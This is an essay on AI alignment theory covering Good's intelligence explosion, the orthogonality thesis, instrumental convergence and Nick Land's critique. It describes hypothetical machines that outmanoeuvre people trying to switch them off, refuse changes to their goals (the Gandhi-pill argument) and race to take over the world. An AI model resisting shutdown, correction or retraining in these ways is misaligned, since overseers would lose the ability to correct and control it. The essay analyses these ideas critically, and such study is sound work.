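# Is an intelligence explosion good, and which goals make an agent seek intelligence? Two questions in alignment theory

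## The two questions and the concepts they need

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design better machines, so that intelligence quickly rises far beyond the human level. The idea is one of the starting points of AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the aims people intend. Writers in the field ask two questions about it. The value question is whether greatly increased intelligence would be good, and why. The goal question is which goals or designs lead an agent to seek more intelligence. An agent here is anything that selects actions according to the results it expects from them, so a person is an agent and a suitably built machine could be one too. To say that a machine "wants" something is to describe how it selects actions, without implying anything about feelings.

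A standard example in alignment theory shows how different the two questions are. Suppose a machine that runs a factory has one final aim, that there be as many paperclips as possible. It could stop bending wire for a while and spend the steel budget on computer chips and on rewriting its own planning software. With better planning it could find cheaper alloys, build faster production lines and outmanoeuvre the people who would like to switch it off. So it takes this option whenever it comes up, until it is far more intelligent than any human.

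The machine seeks this growth because a smarter machine makes more paperclips. Checking that explanation requires facts about the machine and its surroundings, such as what it is built to maximise, what the chips cost, and how much they improve its plans. It doesn't require ethical judgments, so people who disagree about the value of paperclips should still make the same prediction.

Whether the growth is good depends on what happens to the people who share a planet with the machine, whether a world full of paperclips contains anything of value, and perhaps whether a brilliant mind is valuable in itself, whatever it is doing. Judging these requires a standard of value, which we can't get from the machine's design or motives.

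The two answers are easy to confuse because English uses the same words for both. The machine has "a good reason" to upgrade itself, but only in the sense that a burglar has a good reason to buy a better drill. Intelligence is good *for* making paperclips and many other things, and from this people easily conclude that "intelligence is good". People also make the reverse inference. Someone convinced that great intelligence is good may assume that any highly intelligent agent will agree and will try to become more intelligent. Either inference might be defensible, but it needs a further premise.

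### Intelligence and the intelligence explosion

Intelligence here means skill in reaching goals across many environments. A program that plays superb chess but can do nothing else has little of it. The paperclip machine has a great deal, because the abilities it uses to secure steel would work equally well for running a hospital or winning a war. The definition sets no conditions on what an agent's goals are.

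Everyday speech is less strict. For many people, intelligence includes some sense of what is worth doing, so they wouldn't call a system intelligent if it turned a planet into paperclips. That usage is legitimate, but it answers part of the value question by definition. The narrow definition avoids this, but it doesn't prove that enormous skill and a trivial goal can exist in the same mind. That is a substantive and disputed claim, known as the orthogonality thesis.

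The classic argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". (Writers usually date the paper to 1965, as does History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, which treats it as the origin of the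 later idea of a "singularity".)

The early steps are sound only if people designed the first machine, a premise Good leaves unstated. A machine that surpasses every human designer can design better machines than people can. If people designed the first machine, it can therefore design one better than itself, so the second generation is better than the first.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, though, because an explosion needs every generation to bring a sizeable gain, and the definition doesn't guarantee that. Suppose, for simplicity, that a single number measures intelligence. If each generation improves on the last by a tenth, fifty generations multiply the starting level by about 117. If the first gain is a tenth and each later gain is half the one before, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above the start. Good's argument doesn't establish which of these would happen or how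 long a generation would take, which matters a lot if new chips need new factories. Physics also limits intelligence, though human brains seem unlikely to be near that limit.

A second gap bears more directly on the goal question. Good argues that the machine *could* design better machines and then writes as if it *would*. That requires a motive, which people supply in an earlier version of the argument. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, described a good enough machine that "can be put to work" on designing a better one. An explosion could happen this way without any machine seeking intelligence, as long as engineers want better machines and give each generation the job of designing the next. An explosion is therefore poor evidence about the machines' goals.

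Good was less one-sided on the value question than his 1965 paper can make him look. That paper opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", which sounds like plain enthusiasm. But in his 1959 lecture he had written that the explosion would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and make human work unnecessary, and that the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. The outcome would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. The docility proviso is likewise a condition on the machine's aims rather than its intelligence. It is also a little odd, because Good expects the machine itself to explain how to control it, so the machine has to be cooperative before anyone knows how to make it so.

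Turing expected machines to overtake people before Good did. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about machine intelligence, quotes a 1951 passage in which Turing thought that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. The quoted passage doesn't describe machines designing machines. Good added that mechanism, and in the same 1959 passage he raised the question of what aim the machines should have. He discussed both only briefly. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) has a section of about four pages near the front on ultraintelligent machines and their value. Most of the paper is about how to build one, using a theory of how groups of brain cells might store memory and meaning.

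### Goals, and how an agent holds them

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues to help achieve something else. For the paperclip machine, paperclips are the final goal, while steel, electricity and intelligence are instrumental. Despite the name, a final goal can change and need not come last in time. A goal can also be both final and instrumental, as when a student enjoys mathematics and needs it for a job.

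Intelligence-seeking means using resources to become better at predicting, planning and deciding, whatever the motive. This excludes an agent that merely happens to get smarter, for instance because its makers retrain it, in which case the makers are doing the seeking. The boundary is blurry. Learning to navigate counts and buying a map for one journey hardly does, but many cases fall in between.

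The definition leaves out motive because behaviour often doesn't reveal it. The paperclip machine and a machine whose final goal is to have the best mind possible may act alike for a long time, buying the same chips and running the same experiments on their own software. They start to act differently when further thought no longer helps with paperclips. The first machine then goes back to making them, while the second keeps working on its mind.

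To reason about such cases exactly, theorists often give the agent a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. The agent then picks the option with the highest expected number, where each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $a$ is an option, $o$ ranges over the outcomes it might lead to, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of an outcome given that option, and $U(o)$ is the number the agent's utility function assigns to that outcome. These numbers represent only the agent's preferences, not amounts of goodness. Doubling them all, or adding a thousand to each, would not change the agent's choices. A utility function that counts paperclips is mathematically as legitimate as one that counts lives saved. The model is also an idealisation, and real people fit it only roughly because their preferences conflict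 and change over time.

Suppose the paperclip machine can make a million clips this year if it spends the whole year making them. It could instead spend the first tenth of the year improving its planning, with an even chance of doubling its output for the rest of the year and an even chance of no improvement. It would then make either 1.8 million clips or 900,000, an expected 1.35 million, so it improves its planning first.

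Now change one detail: the machine still cares about paperclips only, but clips beyond the first 950,000 count for nothing. Getting on with the job scores the full 950,000. The upgrade scores 950,000 if it works and 900,000 if it fails, an expected 925,000. This machine leaves its own mind alone. (The numbers are invented, and a different cap or a longer time span could tip the choice back.)

Both machines want paperclips, but only one seeks intelligence, so knowing what an agent wants is not enough to tell whether it will seek intelligence. An agent's goal structure is what it wants together with how it wants it: how far ahead it looks, what limits it observes, whether it ever has enough, and what attitude it has to changing itself. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, including greater intelligence.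 Much of the argument over this claim is about which goal structures people have in mind.

### Possible, feasible, desirable

The value question has also been mixed up with doubts about whether an explosion could happen at all. Nick Land, a British philosopher who rejects the separation of intelligence from goals, discussed the subject in the 2010s with a fellow blogger who wrote under the name Nyan. By Land's account in a post titled "Will-to-Think", Nyan asked him to distinguish the "possibility, feasibility, and desirability" of an unconstrained intelligence explosion, one that no human purpose steers.

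On the natural reading, an intelligence explosion is possible if nothing in physics or the nature of minds rules it out, feasible if it could come about given the resources, rivals and institutions that exist, and desirable if we ought to want it. Someone can accept the first two and reject the third, as Nyan roughly did. He granted that an explosion could be brought about, but preferred that people steer the future towards human flourishing. He suspected that Land thought it improper for humans to impose their own direction on a superior intelligence, and asked him to explain. Land replied that possibility, feasibility and desirability are only superficially distinct.

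Nyan's division is worth keeping whatever one makes of the reply, because people often confuse whether an intelligence explosion can or will happen with whether it would be good. Proving an answer to one of these questions would not settle the other.

Nyan's division needs two small repairs to be usable here. First, "desirable" can mean either that agents actually desire a thing or that it deserves to be desired. Nyan meant the latter, so his third item is the value question, while what agents actually desire falls under the goal question. Second, the goal question has no place of its own in the division. It affects feasibility, since an explosion only starts if somebody pursues it, whether the machine or the people who build it. But one can also ask it about a single modest agent in a world where no explosion will ever occur.

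### Six combinations

If the two questions are separate, any answer to one should be compatible with any answer to the other. The table below shows each combination. An agent may seek intelligence as an end, as a means, or not at all, and the outcome may be good or bad, judged by how people fare.

| The agent seeks intelligence | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| As an end | A machine built to value understanding for its own sake keeps improving its mind, does no harm, and publishes what it learns, including cures for diseases | A machine built to have the greatest possible mind covers farmland with computers, and people starve |
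| As a means | A medical machine improves its own reasoning in order to cure malaria, succeeds, and stops | The paperclip machine improves itself and turns cities into paperclips |
| Not at all | An irrigation controller waters the fields for decades and never alters its own program | A controller at a chemical plant, just as static, follows a wrongly set target and poisons a river |

None of the six descriptions contradicts itself on its face, but this is a weak result, because a consistent description can still be of something that would never happen. The table doesn't show how likely each case is. It is consistent with nearly all powerful agents ending up as paperclip machines, and also with none doing so.

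Some people deny that all six are real possibilities. Someone who holds that intelligence improving itself is the good will object to the verdict on the machine that covers the farmland, or at least want the gain in intelligence weighed against the famine. Others doubt that the paperclip machine is possible. They argue that a mind capable of dismantling cities would have examined its own goals and dropped paperclips long before. The irrigation controller looks safe from such objections, but mostly because it is simple and has no competitors. If it had rivals that improved themselves, some would say that it would either start improving itself too or disappear.

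## The view that the two questions are independent

The six cases in the table are real possibilities only if goals and intelligence can vary separately. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that they can. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, have defended the same idea. In their view, an intelligence explosion could be wonderful or terrible for people, depending on the machine's goals.

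### Bostrom's thesis

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom asks readers to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis, final goals on the other, and a possible agent at nearly every point. The axes are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the other. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the narrow skill defined above.

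As part of his case, he warns against trusting intuition about other minds. People imagine other minds by starting from their own, and human minds are very similar. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, yet their brains were nearly identical in design. A machine need not share even the motives that evolution gives animals, such as an interest in food or a fear of injury. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

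The thesis is also linked to the theory of motivation of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. Someone who believes that a glass contains poison will leave it alone if they want to live and may drink it if they want to die. If Hume is right, a very intelligent machine could discover what is good and still not pursue it. This answers an obvious objection to the thesis, that believing something is good would be enough to make the machine pursue it.

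Hume's theory is controversial, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it. He argues that even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a machine might have another desire strong enough to override them, or be extremely intelligent without ever forming them. It might also pursue a goal without having anything that works like a human belief or desire. Likewise, even if there are objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could lack the faculty for grasping them and still plan superbly.

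To show that an agent can plan well without being fully rational, Bostrom borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought such preferences could be irrational. Bostrom's argument requires only that the man isn't necessarily stupid. He might be brilliant at planning, for example by scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

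These moves make the thesis hard to refute, but they won't satisfy a critic who thinks that planning at the highest level requires the moral faculty. Such a critic will want to know why a machine could do without that faculty, not just that it might.

The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions that Bostrom admits. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal. The goal also has to guide the agent's decisions, which may take some intelligence. His most interesting exception is a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid, because it probably wouldn't stay highly intelligent for long.

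He mentions this only to set it aside, but it matters for the question about goals. A goal about the agent's own intelligence affects how intelligent the agent will be. Likewise, a mind whose final goal is to be more intelligent won't stay at a modest level if it can improve itself. Agents may be able to start at nearly any point on the graph, but those that can change themselves won't all stay there.

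### The alien's offer

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on alignment, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that some possible agent pursues any given goal, provided that an agent could work out how to reach it. This condition excludes impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, but it doesn't exclude making paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of working out how to reach the goal. If so, a brilliant paperclip maker would not need a contorted design or a blind spot around its own goal.

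The argument for the strong form starts with an alien who credibly offers people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble responding. They would need to predict how many paperclips a given plan would yield and find a plan that yields a lot. In the notation above, the first task is to estimate $P(o \mid a)$ and the second is to search for an option with a high $EU(a)$, where $U(o)$ is the number of paperclips. The money gives people a reason to make paperclips, but it isn't part of either calculation, so a machine that wants paperclips for their own sake can do the same calculations just as well.

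Even if the payment rose to a galaxy per paperclip, people would still stop to eat, because they can't make paperclips if they starve, and they would still study metallurgy. This also answers the worry that a machine with no curiosity would fall behind one that loves science. If a person can see that research into electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips, the machine without curiosity has the same reason to do that research.

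The paid workers know that paperclips are pointless and don't mind, because they want the galaxies. The comparison could fail if the machine had to avoid noticing the pointlessness. That effort might make it worse at thinking, and a paid superintelligence would then outperform it. Arbital accepts that this would refute the strong form. The natural reply is that paperclips look pointless only to an agent that wants something else, and this machine doesn't. This is persuasive for a machine with one clear goal, but less so for one whose goals are a jumble, as human goals are.

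Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different doubt in the comments on Arbital. Theorists can write formulas for agents with unlimited computing power, and any utility function can be plugged into them. Christiano thought this was the only robust argument for the thesis, and it leaves open whether an *efficient* agent can have any goal. A goal may have to shape a mind's ordinary mid-level processing as well as its top-level choices, in which case complex goals would take more resources to pursue than simple ones. He therefore thought the thesis was more likely to fail for human values than for a goal like making paperclips.

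Yudkowsky was 99 percent confident in the thesis, and Christiano thought that was far too high. They disagreed partly because they used different tests. Yudkowsky would count the thesis as true if a paperclip maker could reach about 95 percent of the cognitive efficiency of any rival with equal resources, whereas Christiano required the gap to vanish as systems became more sophisticated. Christiano didn't think a small gap would matter much, though. In his toy model, two projects race to take over the world, and luck typically changes a project's productivity by a factor of two. A 5 percent handicap then cuts the chance of winning from 50 percent to about 48 percent. On this evidence, the strong form looks like a reasonable conjecture, but 99 percent confidence is hard to justify.

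### The Gandhi pill

The alien pays people to keep working. Nobody pays the machine, so it is unclear why it would keep wanting paperclips once it could rewrite its own goals.

The usual answer is a thought experiment about Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be murdered. Somebody offers him a pill that he knows would make him want to kill. He expects that he would murder people if he took it, and he refuses because he judges that outcome by his current values. The same reasoning applies whether or not the agent's values are good. If the paperclip machine were offered a change that would make it care about the welfare of all thinking beings, it would predict fewer paperclips as a result. It would refuse too, because it judges outcomes by the number of paperclips.

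In symbols, an agent with utility function $U$ has reason to refuse a replacement $V$ whenever

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{keep } U] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{adopt } V]$$

Both sides of the comparison use $U$, the function the agent has when it chooses. If the agent expects ten billion paperclips with its present goal and ten thousand with the new one, it does not switch. The welfare it would have produced under $V$ does not affect the comparison.

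The inequality usually holds, but Bostrom lists cases in which it may not. An agent may lose good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its word. It could make promise-keeping one of its final goals and let others inspect the change. If a steel supplier will deal only with such a machine, and the steel is enough for another ten billion paperclips, adding the new goal can lead to more paperclips. People sometimes accept such changes too. A couple may decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake, although they don't especially care for children at the time.

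The Gandhi argument is about what an agent would choose if it understood the proposed change. It doesn't show that the agent can avoid changing by accident, a question that formal work on goal preservation and arguments about competition address. A reader on Arbital pointed out another gap in the argument. An agent may try to keep its preferences and find that they limit how powerful it can become. For example, an agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might keep these preferences and lose a little money every time a trader took it through the full cycle of trades.

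The argument would prove too much if it also implied that all beliefs are stable, however mistaken. It might seem to imply this, because someone who thinks the sky is green would expect a belief that it is blue to be false, and so should refuse a pill that gave him that belief. The reply on Arbital is that he also has a reason to look up. He can predict that a sensor would give different readings under a blue sky and a green one, and an agent that wants to act effectively will base its belief on the reading. A paperclip maker has no similar reason to base its desire for paperclips on a sensor reading, because that wouldn't lead to more of them. This reply again relies on Hume's separation of belief and desire. Anyone who thinks that a sufficiently good mind finds out what to want, much as it finds out the colour of the sky, will reject the argument at this point.

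### From the thesis to two separate questions

If an agent can have nearly any final goal, and many final goals give it reason to become more intelligent, then intelligence-seeking reveals little about what the agent wants. Suppose that ten machines in a hundred have goals people would welcome, and that nine in ten machines of either kind try to become more intelligent. Ninety machines do so, of which nine have welcome goals. That is one in ten, the same share as before anyone observed their behaviour. (If the two kinds sought intelligence at different rates, the behaviour would be some evidence about their goals.)

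The machines' behaviour doesn't settle the value question either. As Arbital describes it, a paperclip machine computes only the answers to factual questions, chiefly how many paperclips each action would produce. It never calculates the worth of a human life, so when it takes a person apart for materials, it isn't disagreeing with anyone about that worth. People who watched it become superintelligent would learn which programs make a lot of paperclips, but not whether paperclips, or anything else, are worth having. The thesis is therefore compatible with objective moral truth, but it conflicts with the view that anyone who understands what is right must be moved by it, unless one says, as Bostrom suggests, that the machine lacks full understanding.

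Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argue in *Intelligence Explosion* that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. Intelligence might rise just as far in both cases, so the size of the rise can't explain why one outcome is so much worse. An explosion could be controlled through the machine's goals, even if people could no longer switch it off. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, discuss the proposal to give the machine goals that match what people want before it improves itself beyond their reach. They think this may be the only lasting solution.

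Muehlhauser and Helm also explain why people find the contrast hard to keep in mind. Most people like intelligence, so they assume that whoever has more of it also has more of other good qualities. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines may turn out more moral than people, and cited the correlation between low IQ and criminality in humans as partial evidence. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that whatever causes this correlation, perhaps people's brains or social systems, need not exist in a machine. They call their machine a "superoptimizer" to avoid the positive associations of the word "intelligence".

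Wanting the machine to be moral isn't enough either. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a "Golem Genie", an unstoppable being that will enforce whatever moral theory people give it, literally and for ever. If told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that replay a single blissful moment. If told to minimise suffering, it would seem to have reason to kill everyone painlessly. If told to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground. The genie is highly capable in every case, and philosophers have seriously discussed all three theories. The examples show that the outcome depends heavily on the exact goal.

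Under the remedy they favour, the machine would pursue what people *would* want if they knew more and their values fitted together better. On this proposal, better thinking does help to settle what is good, but it starts from human values. A paperclip maker that thought for just as long would have no reason to reach the same conclusions.

The argument that an explosion's worth depends on the machine's goals also assumes that intelligence isn't worth much by itself. That is an ethical premise, and neither orthogonality nor instrumental convergence supplies it. Judging the outcome by what people value is a sensible place to start, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't justify doing so.

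### Possible minds and likely minds

The thesis in its original form is about which machines are possible, while worries about AI are mostly about the machines that people will actually build. Critics accuse its advocates of sliding from one to the other. The modest claim is that a brilliant machine *could* have hostile or absurd goals. A stronger claim is that there is a serious chance it will have them. The strongest is that intelligence and goals have almost no connection in practice, so that a machine's goal is like a random draw from all possible goals, very few of which leave room for people. An advocate may defend the modest claim and then draw a conclusion that needs the strongest. But a goal can be possible without being likely, just as a printing press can print any string of letters but rarely prints gibberish. The name "orthogonality thesis" makes the mistake easier, since statisticians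 often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

A reader on Arbital made much the same complaint, calling the thesis "true-but-useless" if it covers only goals that powerful agents can have, which makes it true by definition. The reader called it "useful-but-implausible" if it covers every goal that nobody has yet ruled out, because later discoveries about intelligence may well rule some out.

A related objection comes from machine learning. In many trained systems, the goal isn't stored separately from the picture of the world, so an engineer can't just swap in a new one, although the graph with two axes suggests otherwise. In model-free reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns from rewards which action to take in each situation, without first building a general model of the world. It takes little computation to run because it doesn't search through plans, and it can ignore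 anything that doesn't affect its reward. But its skill is tied to that reward, so a program that has learned to win a game this way may be useless if someone wants it to lose by a single point. Making goals fully interchangeable would make a system less efficient, and developers may decide against it for that reason.

Defenders reply that this mistakes what the thesis claims. Compare two statements, where $G$ is a final goal and $A$ is a highly intelligent agent:

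$$\forall G\; \exists A : A \text{ pursues } G \qquad\qquad \forall A\; \forall G : A \text{ could take on } G$$

The first is roughly the thesis, leaving aside impossible goals and the other exceptions. The second is false. Arbital gives the counterexample of AIXI-tl, a theoretical design that can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily make it care about diamonds in the world, but some other design could still care about them.

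The reply is mostly right as a reading of Bostrom. He notes that a combination of goal and intelligence can be possible without being easy to build. He also describes ways to predict a superintelligent machine's goals. Competent designers will probably give it the goal they intended, and a machine copied from a human brain may inherit human motives. These real-world connections between intelligence and goals are consistent with the thesis. But he also says that a machine that cares only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That engineering claim may be true, but orthogonality doesn't support it.

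The reply fits the strong form less well. The strong form is about how hard an agent is to design, and Arbital presents it as true in practice. But it concerns a designer who understands minds well enough to build one to specification. Developers today train large networks and then try to find out what they have produced, so a claim about design is little evidence of which goals training tends to produce. The thesis does rule out the assumption that a clever machine must be kind, but how likely it is to be kind has to be estimated from evidence about training.

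The dispute came up again in 2026. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay by the blogger lumpenspace, grants that strange minds are possible but argues that among agents that survive, improve themselves and compete, those whose goals work through greater intelligence have an advantage. Some readers objected that nobody had meant orthogonality as a denial of this. One participant in the debate proposed a separate name, "empirical orthogonality", for the stronger claim that arbitrary final goals would survive real training, self-modification and competition. A person can reject that claim and still accept everything Bostrom says about possible minds, which is roughly lumpenspace's position.

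## The view that intelligence improving itself is the good

Nick Land thinks separating the two questions is a mistake. He holds that intelligence has its own goal, to become more intelligent, and that pursuing this goal is good. He calls this intelligence optimisation. If he is right, one answer covers both questions, because a mind that thinks well enough will seek more intelligence and will be right to do so.

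He made the case in several short posts on his blog, Xenosystems. The posts are part of a neoreactionary and social-Darwinist body of writing that is hostile to democracy and equality. Their argument about intelligence could still be sound even if those politics are wrong.

### Good as self-improving

In "Intelligence and the Good", Land claims that any struggle towards more intelligence is good, even a dim and confused one. The claim is about the direction of the struggle rather than the level of intelligence already reached. On this view, a child struggling with fractions and a machine redesigning its own chips are both moving in the right direction, while a brilliant official who works to keep a population ignorant presumably isn't.

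Land glosses "good" here as "self-improving". If that is all the word means, the claim is true by definition and gives nobody a reason to care. The machine that covers farmland with computers is improving itself, and the people it starves could agree that it is "good" in this sense and still want to stop it. If "good" means worth wanting, the claim is substantive and needs support. Land tries to support it in other posts, mostly by arguing about what minds want, but he then has to connect what minds want to what is worth wanting.

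### Ends that grow out of means

In "Against Orthogonality", Land says his opponents believe that values are "transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that they come to a mind from outside its thinking. He thinks values are immanent, meaning that they arise from thinking itself.

Land starts from instrumental convergence, which his opponents accept. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had described several convergent goals as basic drives, and Land's list includes self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity. Land's opponents treat these drives as means, but he says they "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He argues from natural history: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value."

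Hypertrophy is overgrowth. Evolution made eating pleasant because animals had to eat to survive, and people now eat twelve-course dinners that no animal needs. In *Of Machines and Monkeys*, the blogger Malcolm Pollack finds this history plausible. Love, loyalty and justice may have begun as adaptations that helped social mammals pass on their genes.

I don't think the history supports Land's conclusion, though.

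If means have grown into ends, then they are ends now, and there are many of them. A parent who loves a child isn't secretly trying to replicate genes, much less acquire resources. Land would have to show that every human end grew out of an Omohundro drive, and parental love seems to have grown out of something else. The fact that an end grew out of a means is also no reason to prefer the means.

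The drives are also incomplete on their own. Efficiency means doing some task with few resources, so it can't be a machine's only purpose. Self-preservation depends on what the self includes. If a machine counts its commitment to paperclips as part of itself, preserving itself will look just like pursuing paperclips.

Land answers by making intelligence optimisation the greatest of the drives, so that intelligence works to improve itself and the other drives serve that. This is coherent, because a machine could build up its general ability before it has any particular task, just as a student can prepare for an exam without knowing the questions. But a mind that gets better at chess may not be getting better at medicine. The student needs a syllabus, and the machine likewise needs some way to decide which abilities count and how much, which the goal of becoming more intelligent doesn't provide.

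Elsewhere, Land defines intelligence without mentioning goals, roughly as the power to create improbable order in one place and maintain it by correcting errors. This definition doesn't require a list of what an intelligence should learn. However, a planet covered in paperclips and the factories that keep making them is also a very improbable arrangement. A machine that created and maintained it would do well by this measure and have no reason to change its goal.

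Pollack objects to a different step, Land's claim that looking outside nature for ultimate purposes is incompatible with "techno-scientific integrity" and has no prospect of success. Pollack replies that Land can't know this, and that a purpose standing above nature would have to come from God. His second reply may be more useful to readers who don't believe in God. If nature contains no ultimate purpose, he says, then he is free to choose any goal he likes, such as healthy and happy societies or loving his neighbour, and needn't choose intelligence.

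Land sees modern capitalism as a case of means becoming ends, since tools people made for other purposes come to dominate society. He says that to deplore this is to argue for stupidity. Reza Negarestani, an Iranian philosopher, wrote his first book under Land's influence but now opposes him. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), he answers that practical reason governs optimisation rather than opposing it. Someone who thinks farms exist to feed people can want efficient farming as much as anyone.

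Land also considers the objection that a superintelligence with only these drives would be the end of us, but he barely counts it as an argument. That is fair if the question is which goals machines will pursue, because they could pursue an outcome that is terrible for people. But he also claims that the outcome would be good, and the fate of humanity is obviously relevant to that claim.

### A mind that has to want to think

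In his post "Stupid Monsters", Land attacks the idea of the paperclip machine. He argues that thinking is an activity, and that a mind does it only if something drives it to, so any mind that can think must want to think. He calls this drive the will-to-think. A very advanced mind also examines and redirects its own thoughts, so he finds it absurd that its deepest motive could be an order from outside.

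The argument depends on an ambiguity between having a motive to think and wanting to think for its own sake. It is reasonable to say that a mind needs some motive to think, but that motive could be a desire for something else. The paperclip machine could study metallurgy, and check its own reasoning for errors that waste steel, purely because it wants paperclips.

Land also cites human evolution as evidence. Natural selection applied one criterion, the spread of genes, for billions of years. Land thinks that if anything could build a mind that served a single imposed goal, evolution could. Yet it did not make humans into "paperclippers" of this kind, since no one devotes all their intelligence to having as many descendants as possible, and many people use contraception.

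This evidence should worry anyone who plans to give a machine a goal by rewarding it for the right results, because selecting for a result can produce minds that want something else, as it did in humans. But it doesn't show that intelligence took over. If the will-to-think had displaced the goals of the genes, we would expect people to care about thinking above all, and very few do. People do want to think, but they mostly want food, sex, friendship, status and sleep.

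### The intelligence pill

In "Will-to-Think", a reply to Nyan, Land changes the story of Gandhi and the pill, replacing the pill that would make Gandhi want to kill with one that would make him far more intelligent. The new pill may also lead him to revise his values, even radically. He can't predict the revisions, because only someone who has taken the pill is intelligent enough to think them through.

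Land says the desire to take this pill is the will-to-think. Someone who refuses because their present values might not survive trusts something more than intelligence as a guide to what is right. Land thinks this position is self-contradictory and that nobody can hold it for long.

An ordinary agent with an ordinary goal might take the pill too. Suppose the paperclip machine will make a million clips without it. With the pill it will make ten million if it still wants paperclips afterwards, and none if it doesn't. Let $p$ be the probability that its goal survives. Counting in millions of clips, it should take the pill when

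$$10p > 1, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.1$$

At $p = 0.3$ the machine expects three million clips and accepts, even though it will probably stop caring about them. At $p = 0.05$ it expects half a million and refuses. It thinks equally carefully in both cases, so we can't infer the will-to-think from its accepting or thoughtlessness from its refusing.

Land could reply that this calculation uses the machine's present goal as the standard, when the question is whether that goal deserves to be the standard. The reply has some force for a person. A ten-year-old who could refuse to grow up might do so because adults seem to have lost interest in everything that matters. Most adults think this would be a mistake, partly because they understand things the child can't. Compared with a mind that has taken the pill, we may be like the child.

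But adults' approval of growing up depends on the result. They would object to a childhood that reliably produced torturers, even clever ones. Land's description of the pill also leaves out why the values change. The pill might change someone's values by helping them notice good reasons, which would be a reason to take it, or it might raise their intelligence but damage their capacity for sympathy as a side effect, which would be a reason not to. Since Gandhi can't tell which he will get, he might sensibly ask for a small dose, an antidote, or a chance to talk to somebody who has already taken it. Land leaves out these options by presenting only a choice between yes and no.

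### Thinking about whether to think

Land's most original argument is that the choice is already made once anyone considers it. We can't agree to think about whether to follow the will-to-think, he says, without having already decided. The reasoning resembles an old defence of philosophy attributed to Aristotle, that a person must philosophise even to decide whether to philosophise. With the missing steps filled in, it runs roughly as follows:

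1. Anyone who seriously asks whether to follow the will-to-think is thinking about the question.
2. Thinking about a question in order to settle it means trusting thought to settle it.
3. So anyone who asks has already chosen to think.
4. Someone who concludes by thinking that thought can't be trusted is relying on the very thing they reject.
5. So nobody can consistently reject the will-to-think by thinking. They can only reject it thoughtlessly.
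6. If nobody can consistently reject a commitment by thinking, it binds every thinker unconditionally.
7. So every thinker is committed to more thought without limit, and to creating better minds that can supply it.

Much of this is right. It would be odd to argue at length that arguments are worthless, and Land's reply to anyone who did so would be fair. But the early steps establish only a small commitment, and the conclusion is about a far larger one.

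Let $D(q)$ mean that someone deliberates about question $q$, and let $T(q)$ mean that they are committed to thinking about it. The argument supports the formula on the left and needs the one on the right:

$$\forall q\,\big(D(q) \rightarrow T(q)\big) \qquad\qquad \forall q\; T(q)$$

Under the left-hand formula, anyone who deliberates about a question is committed to thinking about that question. The formula doesn't commit them to thinking about questions they never take up, or to thinking for any particular length of time. A woman in a burning building may think for two seconds about which staircase to use, and she would be foolish to go on for ten minutes. She can conclude that she should stop thinking without contradicting herself.

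People can also use reasoning to decide where reasoning should stop. Suppose that several patients need the same kidney and are equally likely to benefit. Their doctors might consider the matter carefully and conclude that they should draw lots, because it would be wrong for anyone to deliberate about whose life is worth more. Step 4 rules out the conclusion that thought is never to be trusted, but the doctors' conclusion is far narrower, as is the conclusion that one shouldn't take a particular pill. The sixth step therefore fails, because someone can reject *unlimited* thinking without rejecting all thinking.

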